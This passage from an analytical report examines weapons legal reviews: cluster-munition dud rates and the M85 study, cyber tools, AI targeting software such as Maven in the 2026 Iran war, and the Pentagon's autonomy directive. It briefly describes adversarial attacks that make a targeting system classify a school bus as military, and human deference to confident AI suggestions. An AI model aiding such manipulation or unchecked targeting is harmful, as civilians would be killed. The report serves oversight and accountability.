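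Selection is unlikely to explain the gap between these results and the claimed failure rate of 1 per cent, though. If bomblets failed independently at that rate, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. Such shells would be more common than this because bomblets from the same shell share its spin and probably its production batch, but the researchers found high failure rates at all three sites where they could calculate one. It is therefore safer to conclude that the failure rate was well above 1 per cent than that it was 10 per cent.

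Israel also fired a nearly identical bomblet without the self-destruct mechanism, and Human Rights Watch found both versions in Lebanon. King and colleagues photographed the duds to avoid counting the wrong one, since the two fuzes look different.

Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was leading the campaign for a treaty, and Norwegian People's Aid was part of that campaign. But cluster shells made up 40 per cent of Norway's artillery ammunition, so its defence researchers were helping to discredit their own army's stockpile.

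The manufacturer also defended the M85 by counting only armed duds as "hazardous". In early 2007 it told an Australian Senate committee that the M85's hazardous dud rate was 0.06 per cent. Norwegian scientists expected unarmed duds to be safe. To check, they put 93 unarmed M85s from the 2006 tests into cement mixers for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling and transport, and 18 exploded.

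### Why the treaty has no failure rate

In February 2007 Norway began treaty talks outside the CCW, much as Canada had done for landmines. The draft text at the Vienna talks that December banned every munition that releases explosive submunitions, except those on a list that the drafters had left blank. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for adding it to the list. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland argued that accurate and reliable cluster munitions should stay legal.

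The M85 study came out at this meeting. *Unacceptable harm*, a history of the treaty from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), judges that the study perhaps had more immediate impact than any other in the process, and that it "effectively won the burden of proof battle". Britain, Slovakia and Switzerland kept defending self-destruct fuzes, but fewer and fewer delegates found their case tenable.

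The study also gave negotiators a practical reason to reject any percentage limit, because nobody could have checked compliance. They would have had to agree on the ground, propellant charge and age of ammunition for testing, and on whether an average failure rate was good enough. Most governments and manufacturers did not publish their tests. Compliance also depended on which duds were counted. Germany had proposed a CCW protocol with a 1 per cent limit on "dangerous" duds. King and colleagues imagine a test of 5,000 bomblets that leaves 350 duds, 35 of them armed. The failure rate is 7 per cent, but the weapon passes because only the armed duds count as "dangerous", and they make up 0.7 per cent of the bomblets.

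The final negotiations took place in Dublin in May 2008. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who led the talks on definitions, questioned governments about the humanitarian effects of each weapon they wanted to exempt. He often asked King, one of the M85's main critics, for a technical assessment, which gave King unusual influence. In the first week, the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, ordered his defence ministry to reassess its remaining cluster munitions. The convention that states adopted at the end of the month banned the M85.

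### The five criteria

The convention covers submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms. Under the definition, which the Parliament of Australia reproduces, a munition is exempt from the ban only if it meets all five criteria set "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". An M85 shell meets none of them.

| Criterion | What it achieves | M85 shell |
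|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Limits the area hit and the number of possible duds | 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Rules out small bomblets that a child can easily pick up | 292 grams |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Replaces scattered explosions with attacks on individual objects | Explodes on whatever it hits |
| Each has electronic self-destruction | Destroys a submunition that has not exploded | Burning powder, not electronic |
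| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Makes a remaining dud inoperable | None |

The first two limits partly reflect bargaining. UNIDIR notes that the French–Swedish BONUS shell and the German SMArt 155, which carry two submunitions each, fall outside the ban. The American BLU-108 is banned because it has too many submunitions and they are too light. Its manufacturer argued that the BLU-108 also attacked individual targets and became inert if it failed. France wanted the upper weight limit of 20 kilograms to protect a weapon it used against runways.

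The M999, a newer Israeli shell, shows why it matters that a weapon must meet every criterion to escape the ban. It reportedly carries nine submunitions, just under the limit. The Open Source Munitions Portal, an online archive of weapon photographs, has an image of the shell's remnants and classes the submunitions as the same general type as the M85 (OSMP, 2025). Submunitions of that type normally explode on impact without detecting a target, so the shell would still fall under the ban, though Israel has not joined the convention.

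### A target-selecting sensor as a safeguard

A sensor-fuzed submunition descends slowly over the target area while its sensors scan the ground for something that resembles an armoured vehicle. When the sensors detect a match, the submunition fires a metal slug at the object. Nobody confirms the target after the submunition is launched from the gun. This makes it an autonomous weapon as the term was used in later debates, although it searches only a small area for a short time.

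The negotiators were worried about explosions across a wide area and about duds, and a sensor substantially reduces the first problem. An M85 explodes wherever it lands, whether or not a vehicle is nearby. Richard Moyes, a campaigner who helped negotiate the definition, argued that a cluster munition is defined by spreading explosive force over an area, and a weapon that attacks one object at a time does this much less. Norwegian People's Aid still lists sensor-fuzed weapons among the alternatives that armies should buy.

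However, the criterion does not specify what the object must be. A submunition that detected and destroyed a bus would have engaged "a single target object", just as one that destroyed a tank would. The general rules of distinction and proportionality still apply to the attack, but a reviewer could confirm that a weapon meets all five criteria without learning how often its sensor picks the wrong vehicle. The criterion also depends on what the submunition is "designed" to do, so a state does not have to show how well it performs.

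There was also less evidence about sensors than about fuzes. The negotiators rejected the M85 after a test of 9,408 bomblets and a field study. King and colleagues note that a live-fire test of sensor-fuzed weapons large enough to be statistically meaningful would be prohibitively expensive. In Lebanon, they could measure the M85's failures by counting the duds left on the ground. That method would not find a sensor's mistakes, because when a sensor selects a bus, the charge explodes as intended and leaves no dud. To identify the mistake, an investigator would have to know what the target was and who was in it.

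The limit of nine submunitions at least caps the number of such mistakes per shell. The Ottawa treaty, by contrast, bans antipersonnel mines that trigger automatically.

### The American 1 per cent standard

The United States did not join the convention and instead set a limit on failure rates. In June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin talks ended, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that after 2018 American forces use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded across the range of environments in which they were meant to operate. This was stricter than requiring the same rate in a test on a gravel field, but the policy counted only submunitions that had armed, which made it easier to meet. The M85 would have passed easily on the Norwegian tests, in which about 0.1 per cent of the armed submunitions failed, but not on the evidence from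 Lebanon.

The armed services did not replace their old stocks in time. In November 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, dropped the deadline without setting a new one and let commanders keep using older cluster munitions until better ones were available. The 1 per cent standard remained for new purchases, but the absolute limit on use never took effect.

In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send Ukraine artillery shells filled with older American bomblets. Congress had barred exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent, so he used a waiver. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said the shells would have failure rates of no more than 2.35 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for Russian ones. The Pentagon based its figure on five tests between 1998 and 2020 but did not publish the results. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least seven announced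 transfers by October 2024. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reports that some of the weapons apparently passed through Germany, a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

There is good reason to doubt the 2.35 per cent figure. King and colleagues found that claimed failure rates of 2 to 6 per cent had long been normal for bomblets without self-destruction, while clearance organisations reported rates of 10 to 30 per cent or more after wars. Most of the bomblets fired into Lebanon in 2006 were older American types, including the M42 and M46, which are also in the shells sent to Ukraine. The mine action centre in Lebanon considered 25 per cent a realistic failure rate for all types together. One of these American shells, the M864, holds 72 bomblets, so it would leave fewer than two duds at the Pentagon's rate and 18 at 25 per cent.

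Nobody appears to have published a count from Ukraine to show which figure is closer. Ukraine promised to record where it fired the shells, and those records could supply the totals that researchers lacked in Lebanon. Casualty figures are a poor substitute. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. Worldwide, attacks caused 946 of the casualties and duds caused 117. Both Russia and Ukraine use these weapons, and the casualty figures do not show whose bomblets caused the harm.

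More transfers are likely. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) reports that the State Department told Congress in August 2026 about a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, and that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) says the United States and Türkiye have both recently disclosed plans to supply Ukraine.

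### Lithuania's withdrawal and the conference in Laos

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the convention (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Major Findings Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025). Its government cited regional security, and at least 47 countries condemned the decision.

Claims about better fuzes have also returned. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025), published with a new issue of the M85 study, responds to claims that "enhanced safety mechanisms" now minimise the humanitarian problem, and cites Lithuania's withdrawal notice as an example. It says that no cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the study's conclusions. It presents no new tests, and the organisation can hardly know how every weapon in development will perform. But after the M85, a government that relies on a better fuze should have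 to show results from realistic conditions, and Lithuania does not seem to have published any.

The organisation's argument about numbers applies whatever fuze is used. The organisation compares two versions of an American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets, and assumes that 10 per cent of the warheads and 10 per cent of the bomblets fail to explode. Firing 500 missiles would then leave 50 unexploded warheads with the first version and 47,500 unexploded bomblets with the second.

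The parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions held their third review conference in Vientiane from 14 to 18 September 2026. Xinhua's *3rd cluster munitions review conference opens in Laos* (2026) describes Laos as one of the countries most affected by cluster munitions. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports that the convention's new five-year action plan includes more on climate and the environment than earlier plans.

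Despite Lithuania's departure, the convention had 112 parties by then, including its newest, Vanuatu, and 42 had destroyed their declared stocks, according to DanChurchAid. The charity lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which has joined the convention, as confirmed users of cluster munitions in 2025 and the first half of 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds Hezbollah, which denies using them. In March 2026, Hezbollah rockets scattered bomblets over a residential street in Metula, in northern Israel. Soldiers cleared the area, but one resident still tells his son not to fetch his ball if it rolls into the grass.

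## How weapons reviews have dealt with cyber tools and AI

Apart from ageing, the M85 stayed the same from year to year, but its test results still misled the armies that relied on them. Software adds another difficulty because its owner can rewrite it after the test. Lawyers faced this problem early on, when they reviewed cyber tools, the programs armed forces use to disrupt or damage an enemy's computers and the machinery those computers control.

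### When code counts as a weapon

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and a weapon is something a force can attack with. A program that destroys a power station's turbine is clearly a weapon. It is less clear that a program that wipes an army's supply records is one, because it causes no physical damage. Buchan cites Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand among the states that treat causing some virtual harm, such as disabling a network or deleting data, as an attack. A state that takes this view has to review such a program as a weapon, but a state that requires physical damage may not have to.

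CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, part of an online guide from a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, describes the definition of a cyber weapon as unsettled but includes at least every tool capable of an attack. In *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations*, Biller and Schmitt (2019) address whether code fits any of the categories in Article 36. One reason for doubt is that code only gives instructions to a machine, and the machine does the damage.

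The broader term "means of warfare" makes this dispute less important in practice. A tool that only copies an enemy's files is hardly a weapon, but it may still need a review as a means of warfare if forces use those files to choose targets.

The general rules on weapons seldom rule out a cyber tool because, as CCDCOE explains, they do not prohibit a tool that forces can use lawfully in some way. The clearest exception would be a program that spreads by itself and damages every computer it reaches. Spreading alone does not make a tool indiscriminate. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, infected computers in many countries but was designed to damage only the kind of equipment used at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

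### Code that changes hours before use

A cyber tool often depends on a flaw in one version of the target's software. Suppose that in March, lawyers approved a unit's program for shutting down an air-defence radar. The evening before a raid in June, the radar's operators install an update that closes the flaw. The unit has six hours to find another way in, which is far too little time for a ministry to collect technical reports and consult experts for a new review.

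Experts who considered this kind of problem accepted a shorter procedure. The first *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, an unofficial guide that a group of international lawyers published in 2013, had a rule on weapons review. In the second edition, from 2017, most of the experts concluded that advice from a legal adviser "at the relevant level of command" can replace a formal review. It also treats a tool as new after "significant changes". If the unit finds a different way into the radar but the effect is the same, the change is probably not significant. A new route through a network that also serves a hospital would be a significant change.

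Buchan agrees that the law lets a commander carry out a review, but doubts that such a review works for complex technology. A commander and a legal adviser in the field may not understand the system or be able to reach the engineers who do. They may also lack the expertise to check it against all the law that Article 36 covers, including human rights law. The lawyer is also less independent under the shorter procedure, because they advise the officer who wants to use the tool.

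Armies now modify physical weapons almost as fast. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* argues that the pace of change on the front line in Ukraine strains American review policy. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development, Acquisition, Deployment* (2026) reports that the ICRC brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv in April 2026 to discuss reviews of weapons that many groups develop and modify.

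Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, propose using the experience with cyber tools to decide which AI systems need a review and when. The comparison helps with timing, but it is less helpful for judging what a change does. Retraining a neural network can change millions of numbers at once, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the system's behavior will change, whereas a programmer who alters a cyber tool by hand knows which lines have changed and roughly why.

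### Software that proposes targets

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets while a human formally decides. Whether it needs a legal review depends mainly on whether it affects offensive capability directly enough to be a means of warfare. Boulanin and Verbruggen would review a surveillance system if it collects and processes information used in targeting. On this reading, Buchan excludes from review software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

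Buchan concludes that three systems Israel reportedly used in Gaza after October 2023 are means of warfare because they help the army find what it attacks. According to press reports, Lavender combines data to mark suspected members of armed groups, including low-ranking ones, as potential targets. Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks marked people to their homes. Buchan counts all three as means of warfare even though, in the accounts he relies on, human analysts check the suggestions from Lavender and Gospel, and officers make the final decisions.

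Buchan's treatment of Where's Daddy? shows what a review of such software could achieve. The system is meant to find people at home, where their families and neighbours are likely to be, and killing a low-ranking fighter brings little military advantage to weigh against those deaths. Its intended use therefore risks disproportionate harm even if the tracking is perfect. Buchan would have the reviewer warn commanders of this risk, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike, and tell them to consider waiting or using a smaller weapon. Israel is not a party to the Protocol and does not appear to have published a review of any of the three systems.

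The category matters most for the United States, which reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general. Buchan counts software as part of a weapon system if it is integral to the weapon. His example is Iron Dome, the Israeli air-defence system, which he describes as running without interruption from detecting a rocket to firing at it. A program that gives a list to a human planner interrupts that process, so American policy might not require a weapons review of it, even if it influences thousands of strikes.

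The main American program of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Hudson (2026) reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status. A state bound by Article 36 would have to review such a system when buying it if it is a means of warfare. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a review of Maven.

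Maven also uses general-purpose language models, which companies built for writing and answering questions. Reports differ on what these models did in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes Anthropic's model Claude as scanning and summarising documents.
- The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.
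- Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that xAI's model Grok generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets that forces engaged within 96 hours.

Even the total number of targets struck is uncertain, since Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* puts it at nearly 2,000 in the first four days.

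A reviewer would not have to decide which account is right, because a model that summarises files about a site already processes information used in targeting. It therefore falls under the definition even if it never proposes a target. A summary leaves things out, and a planner who reads only the summary may never learn what they were. This distinguishes the model from email, which delivers a report unchanged. Without that distinction, email would be a means of warfare too.

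A language model that a company built for office work is not exempt either. Buchan says that surveillance software developed for the police is due for review once the state identifies a military use for it. By the same reasoning, an army should review a language model when it decides to connect one to a targeting system. The review would examine that use and could leave aside the model's other capabilities.

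### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey count at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to Egypt Independent. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) recounts that the investigative group Bellingcat identified an American Tomahawk missile in footage of the area. An official said that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, according to a report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

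The broad cause is also fairly clear. The school building had been part of the adjacent military base until a fence separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One (2026), but it was still on an American target list. Investigators found that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen and the military's systems did not share information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said in a documentary that staff had repeatedly warned their superiors about old records. The agency's rules required each developed target to be rechecked every three to five years.

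It has not been established whether AI played a part in the strike. When reporters asked, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon had not released the investigation's findings by late September. Nobody has shown publicly that Maven proposed this target or raised its priority, or that a language model summarised the file on it.

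Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say the base was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. That is speculation, because software that relied on the same database could have repeated the error.

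Woodcock and Dorsey think that asking only whether AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow. They argue that Maven and similar systems turn old intelligence into strikes faster than people can check it. This is a plausible danger for the campaign as a whole, given how many targets forces struck in the first days. It explains the Minab strike less well, because the target had apparently been on file for years and the missile hit in the first hours of the war. Staff had time to find the mistake long before the software sped up the process, though they may have had too many targets to recheck in the last two days before the strike.

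On the public evidence, Minab is not an alignment failure. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said the AI systems in the war largely worked as programmed. A system that passes on a false record unchanged has a data problem, unlike the loitering munition in the earlier example, which had learned the wrong rule from accurate pictures.

A weapons review of Maven might still have helped. A reviewer could have asked how the system treats a record that nobody has checked for ten years, and whether the planner sees its age. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike so that it can reassess underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. None of these features required knowing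 about Minab in advance. Maven still cannot correct the official databases.

### When an update makes a system new

Those changes raise the question of when a state has to review a system again. Buchan would require a new review when a system changes materially or when the state's legal obligations change, but he rejects continuous review. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through "in-service use", and Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders argued for a similar approach in 2023. The wording of British policy is close to Australia's, since it calls for further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability.

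The changes to Maven should lead to a review under any of these standards, because the software now has a new function, helping to judge whether a building is military or civilian. It is harder to decide whether retraining calls for a review, because the software's function stays the same.

Suppose the army with the loitering munition retrains its software for winter, using pictures of military vehicles painted white. The old version identified 990 of the 1,000 test vehicles correctly, and its ten errors were all on civilian vehicles in columns. The new version gets 992 right, raising accuracy from 99 to 99.2 per cent. It no longer makes those ten errors, but it marks 8 of the 20 white ambulances in the test as military, all of which the old version got right.

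Buchan's examples of material change are changes in a system's purpose, such as a defensive program that starts pursuing attackers. An official who followed those examples would probably put the winter version into service without a review. A change in which vehicles get attacked is arguably material too, and Buchan's test allows for that because he wants each case judged individually. But the official would learn of the change only by comparing the two versions' results for each type of vehicle, so somebody has to test every version to find out whether it needs a review.

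Whole-life review deals with this better, but it requires many more reviews. An army that retrains its software weekly would produce 52 versions in a year, while Sweden's review delegation handles two or three weapons. Lawyers who had to approve every version would soon be approving some without reading the paperwork. In practice, engineers would probably have to test each version and show lawyers only the worrying results. Buchan's approach would lead to much the same arrangement if armies took the testing seriously. The two approaches differ mainly when nobody tests, because the army has then broken its own rules under whole-life review but can say under Buchan's approach that it knew of no material change.

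A company's update to a language model is a problem for both approaches. Suppose an army uses a model to summarise files on possible targets, and the company replaces it with a newer one that writes shorter summaries. The new model usually leaves out the date an analyst last checked a site, which the old one usually included. The army has changed nothing, and the model's job is the same. The company might describe the update as an improvement in style, without knowing that the dates mattered to anyone.

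Under Buchan's test, losing the dates could well be material, but the army might not notice. Whole-life review would require someone to check, but only if the army knows that the model has changed. The army would need a contract that gives it advance notice of updates and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one. Article 36 does not mention such terms, but it does place the duty of review on the state. The ICRC advises that a buyer cannot rely on the seller's view of legality, and this applies to updates as much as to the original purchase.

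### Reviewing each function the software takes over

Reviewers traditionally concentrate on the weapon itself, asking what injuries it causes and whether forces can aim it. This misses much of what matters when software makes choices that soldiers used to make. Copeland, an Australian legal scholar, has proposed a functional approach, in which the reviewer identifies each function delegated to the system, finds the legal rules that govern it, and asks whether the system can perform it within those rules.

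For the loitering munition, the questions might look like this:

| Function | Who performs it | Main rule | What the reviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the area and time | Officer | Precautions | Does the officer know who else uses the roads? |
| Telling military vehicles from civilian ones | Software | Distinction | How often is it wrong for buses, ambulances and civilian columns? |
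| Weighing civilian harm against advantage | Officer, before launch | Proportionality | How much can change on the ground before the strike? |
| Calling off the attack | Software, or an operator with a radio link | Precautions | Can either of them recognise a mistake in time? |

This approach would have improved the review in the earlier example, because the second row prompts the reviewer to ask for the errors on civilian columns. The third row reveals a gap, because the officer may have made the judgement about civilian harm an hour before the munition strikes.

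The approach can also show that a condition is unworkable. Buchan thinks a reviewer should restrict autonomous incendiary weapons to structures and unoccupied vehicles. If the software has to determine whether a vehicle is unoccupied, the reviewer needs evidence that it can.

The law does not set an acceptable error rate for any row of the table, so a reviewer who learns that the software misjudges 2 per cent of civilian vehicles still has to decide whether that is lawful. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Opinio Juris, 2026) makes a related point when it calls legal reviews a procedural mechanism and not a normative one. The approach also assumes that the reviewer can list the functions in advance. This is realistic for a munition that searches and dives, but less so for a system that makes its own plans, because it may take on tasks that nobody listed.

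### Four obstacles and the conditions a reviewer can impose

Buchan lists four obstacles to reviewing AI systems, including opacity, poor training data and learning after deployment. These three make test results a less reliable guide to how a system will behave in service.

The last obstacle is adversarial attack, in which somebody deliberately makes the system go wrong. An attacker could break into the software during development or use and reprogram it to attack civilians. An attacker could also manipulate the system's inputs. In one of Buchan's examples, someone alters the appearance of a school bus so that the system identifies it as a military transport. Ordinary tests reveal little about this risk, because nobody has altered the vehicles in the test pictures to deceive the system.

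He puts the burden on the technical experts, who have to satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may limit it to defensive use or to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If those measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may conclude that forces cannot lawfully use the system at all.

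Limiting a system to defence reduces the number of situations it encounters, but an air-defence system can still mistake an airliner for a bomber. Limiting the environment works well when the danger is visible, such as fog or snow. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures may not describe the current version, but a reviewer at the time could have used them to write a restriction. A restriction that protects the refugee convoy is much harder to write, because the convoy might travel on a clear day along the same roads where the army tested the munition.

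Human control could in principle help with all four obstacles if the person has the time and information to disagree. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that people tend to defer to the suggestions of a system that seems confident, especially under time pressure. They report that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. One officer checking all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, and a team of twenty sharing the work would have 72 seconds. A reviewer who requires human control would therefore also have to limit how many targets each person may approve in an hour.

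## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

The American armed forces have a second check, besides the legal review, for weapons that choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, introduced it in November 2012 as Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon issued a new version in January 2023. Few governments have published anything as detailed about how they approve autonomous weapons. The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress, and President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026.

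### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator watches and can stop also count. The directive's 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, used "human operator". Dropping the word "human" seems to change nothing, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

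The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. The loitering munition in the earlier example is therefore autonomous, because the officer sends it to look for military vehicles in general. If he had picked out one column on a screen and sent the munition after it, the weapon would be semi-autonomous, even if the same software did the tracking.

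This definition depends on intended use. A weapon meant for both semi-autonomous and autonomous use needs the extra approval, known as the senior review. A weapon that can choose its own targets does not need the review if the Pentagon intends to use it only semi-autonomously. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons able to run fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones. Commanders may not switch them to autonomous use without approval. But the switch may take only a change of setting, as with the override on the Army's Spider, and a unit would have a strong reason to make it if the enemy were jamming its radio link.

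The directive does not apply to mines, cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion seems to cover software such as Maven, which proposes targets to a human planner. American policy on legal reviews may have the same gap, so such software could escape both checks.

For the weapons it does cover, the directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service on this requirement. She writes that a human must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but it can then operate on its own, without manual control. On that reading, the officer who sends the munition over the road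 has exercised judgement even if he never sees the bus.

A Pentagon official described the policy differently in 2026, telling NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require a person to approve each target, if that is what the official meant. It exists largely to set out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that attack without that step.

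### Two approvals and a waiver

An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can do a good deal of work before they need approval. Fielding means operational use, not trials in an exercise.

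The officials have to verify seven points each time. The main ones are these:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations of the system, its controls and the training show that it works |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon is designed to stay within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate point |
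| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risk to them | No separate point |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Correcting mistakes | No separate point | Tests show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
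| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The point about people and objects that are not targets is most relevant to the refugee convoy, but it appears only in the list for the first stage, when there is a design but little test data. By the second stage somebody may have the results on civilian columns, but the directive does not specifically tell officials to ask for them. It also sets no maximum error rate, whereas the American policy on cluster munitions gave a figure, 1 per cent, that someone could check. The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing work towards "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which suggests that the Pentagon did not have them in 2023.

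Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises and the targets are equipment
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

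The second exemption fits defensive systems that navies have used for decades, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots at incoming missiles. The operator may have only seconds to react, and a missile carries no people. But the exemption refers to equipment in general, which includes aircraft carrying a crew and occasionally passengers. A service that relies on an exemption should document its reasons before development and again before fielding.

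The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers only the officials' approvals and the points they verify. The separate rules on testing and legal review still apply, although a service in a hurry may be tempted to shorten both.

### Testing before and after a weapon enters service

The directive requires verification and validation for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from the senior review. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification meets the real need. The loitering munition, with its 99 per cent accuracy, might pass verification but fail validation, because an army that needs to attack military vehicles also needs to avoid hitting buses. Testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the closest the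 directive comes to requiring testers to look for behavior nobody specified. Its rule on AI is narrower and requires tests that the AI is robust "according to design requirements".

Much of the testing after a weapon's first operational trials depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees tests of weapons in realistic conditions. As the director instructs, the services collect data on the system and test any further changes to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". They also look for new "operating states". The directive defines an operating state only as a variable that reflects the system's status, but searching, tracking and attacking would be obvious examples. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require testing the whole weapon again.

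These rules suit software that engineers write by hand better than software they retrain. In the earlier example, the winter version of the munition's software stopped marking civilian columns as military but began marking white ambulances as military. It still searches, tracks and attacks, so it has no new state to test. The general rule applies because retraining is a change, but the tests would reveal the new error only if the testers treated recognising ambulances as a critical safety feature and had pictures of white ones.

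The update probably would not go back to the three senior officials either. They have to review a modified weapon again only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. The more broadly the officials worded that approval, the more retraining it allows. For example, an approval for "military vehicles" would cover snow, but one for "military vehicles in temperate terrain" might not.

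The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the surroundings, even when the software stays the same. This improves on a review that ends when the weapon enters service, because the munition's problems began with a road full of refugees rather than a software update. The monitoring works only if somebody recognises that such a road differs from the test range in a way that matters.

### How the senior review fits with the legal review

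The senior review is in addition to the weapons review. The officials must have a preliminary legal review before they approve development and a complete one before they approve fielding. Weapons exempt from the senior review still need a legal review. The services also have to arrange a legal review when they intend to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, though the directive does not specify how large a modification has to be to require one.

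The officials can turn down a lawful weapon because it is unreliable or hard to control. Parks could not do this with blinding lasers in 1988. The senior review lets officials make that kind of decision at the start of development. However, they are insiders, since two of the three at each stage are responsible for military requirements and for developing or buying weapons.

The directive also differs from Article 36 in its aim, which is to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It defines failure to include a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed", and it lists unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes. The munition that hits the bus meets both definitions even though no part of it is broken. A lawyer applying Article 36 would have to reach the same conclusion by asking which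 effects were foreseeable.

### What the Pentagon has disclosed

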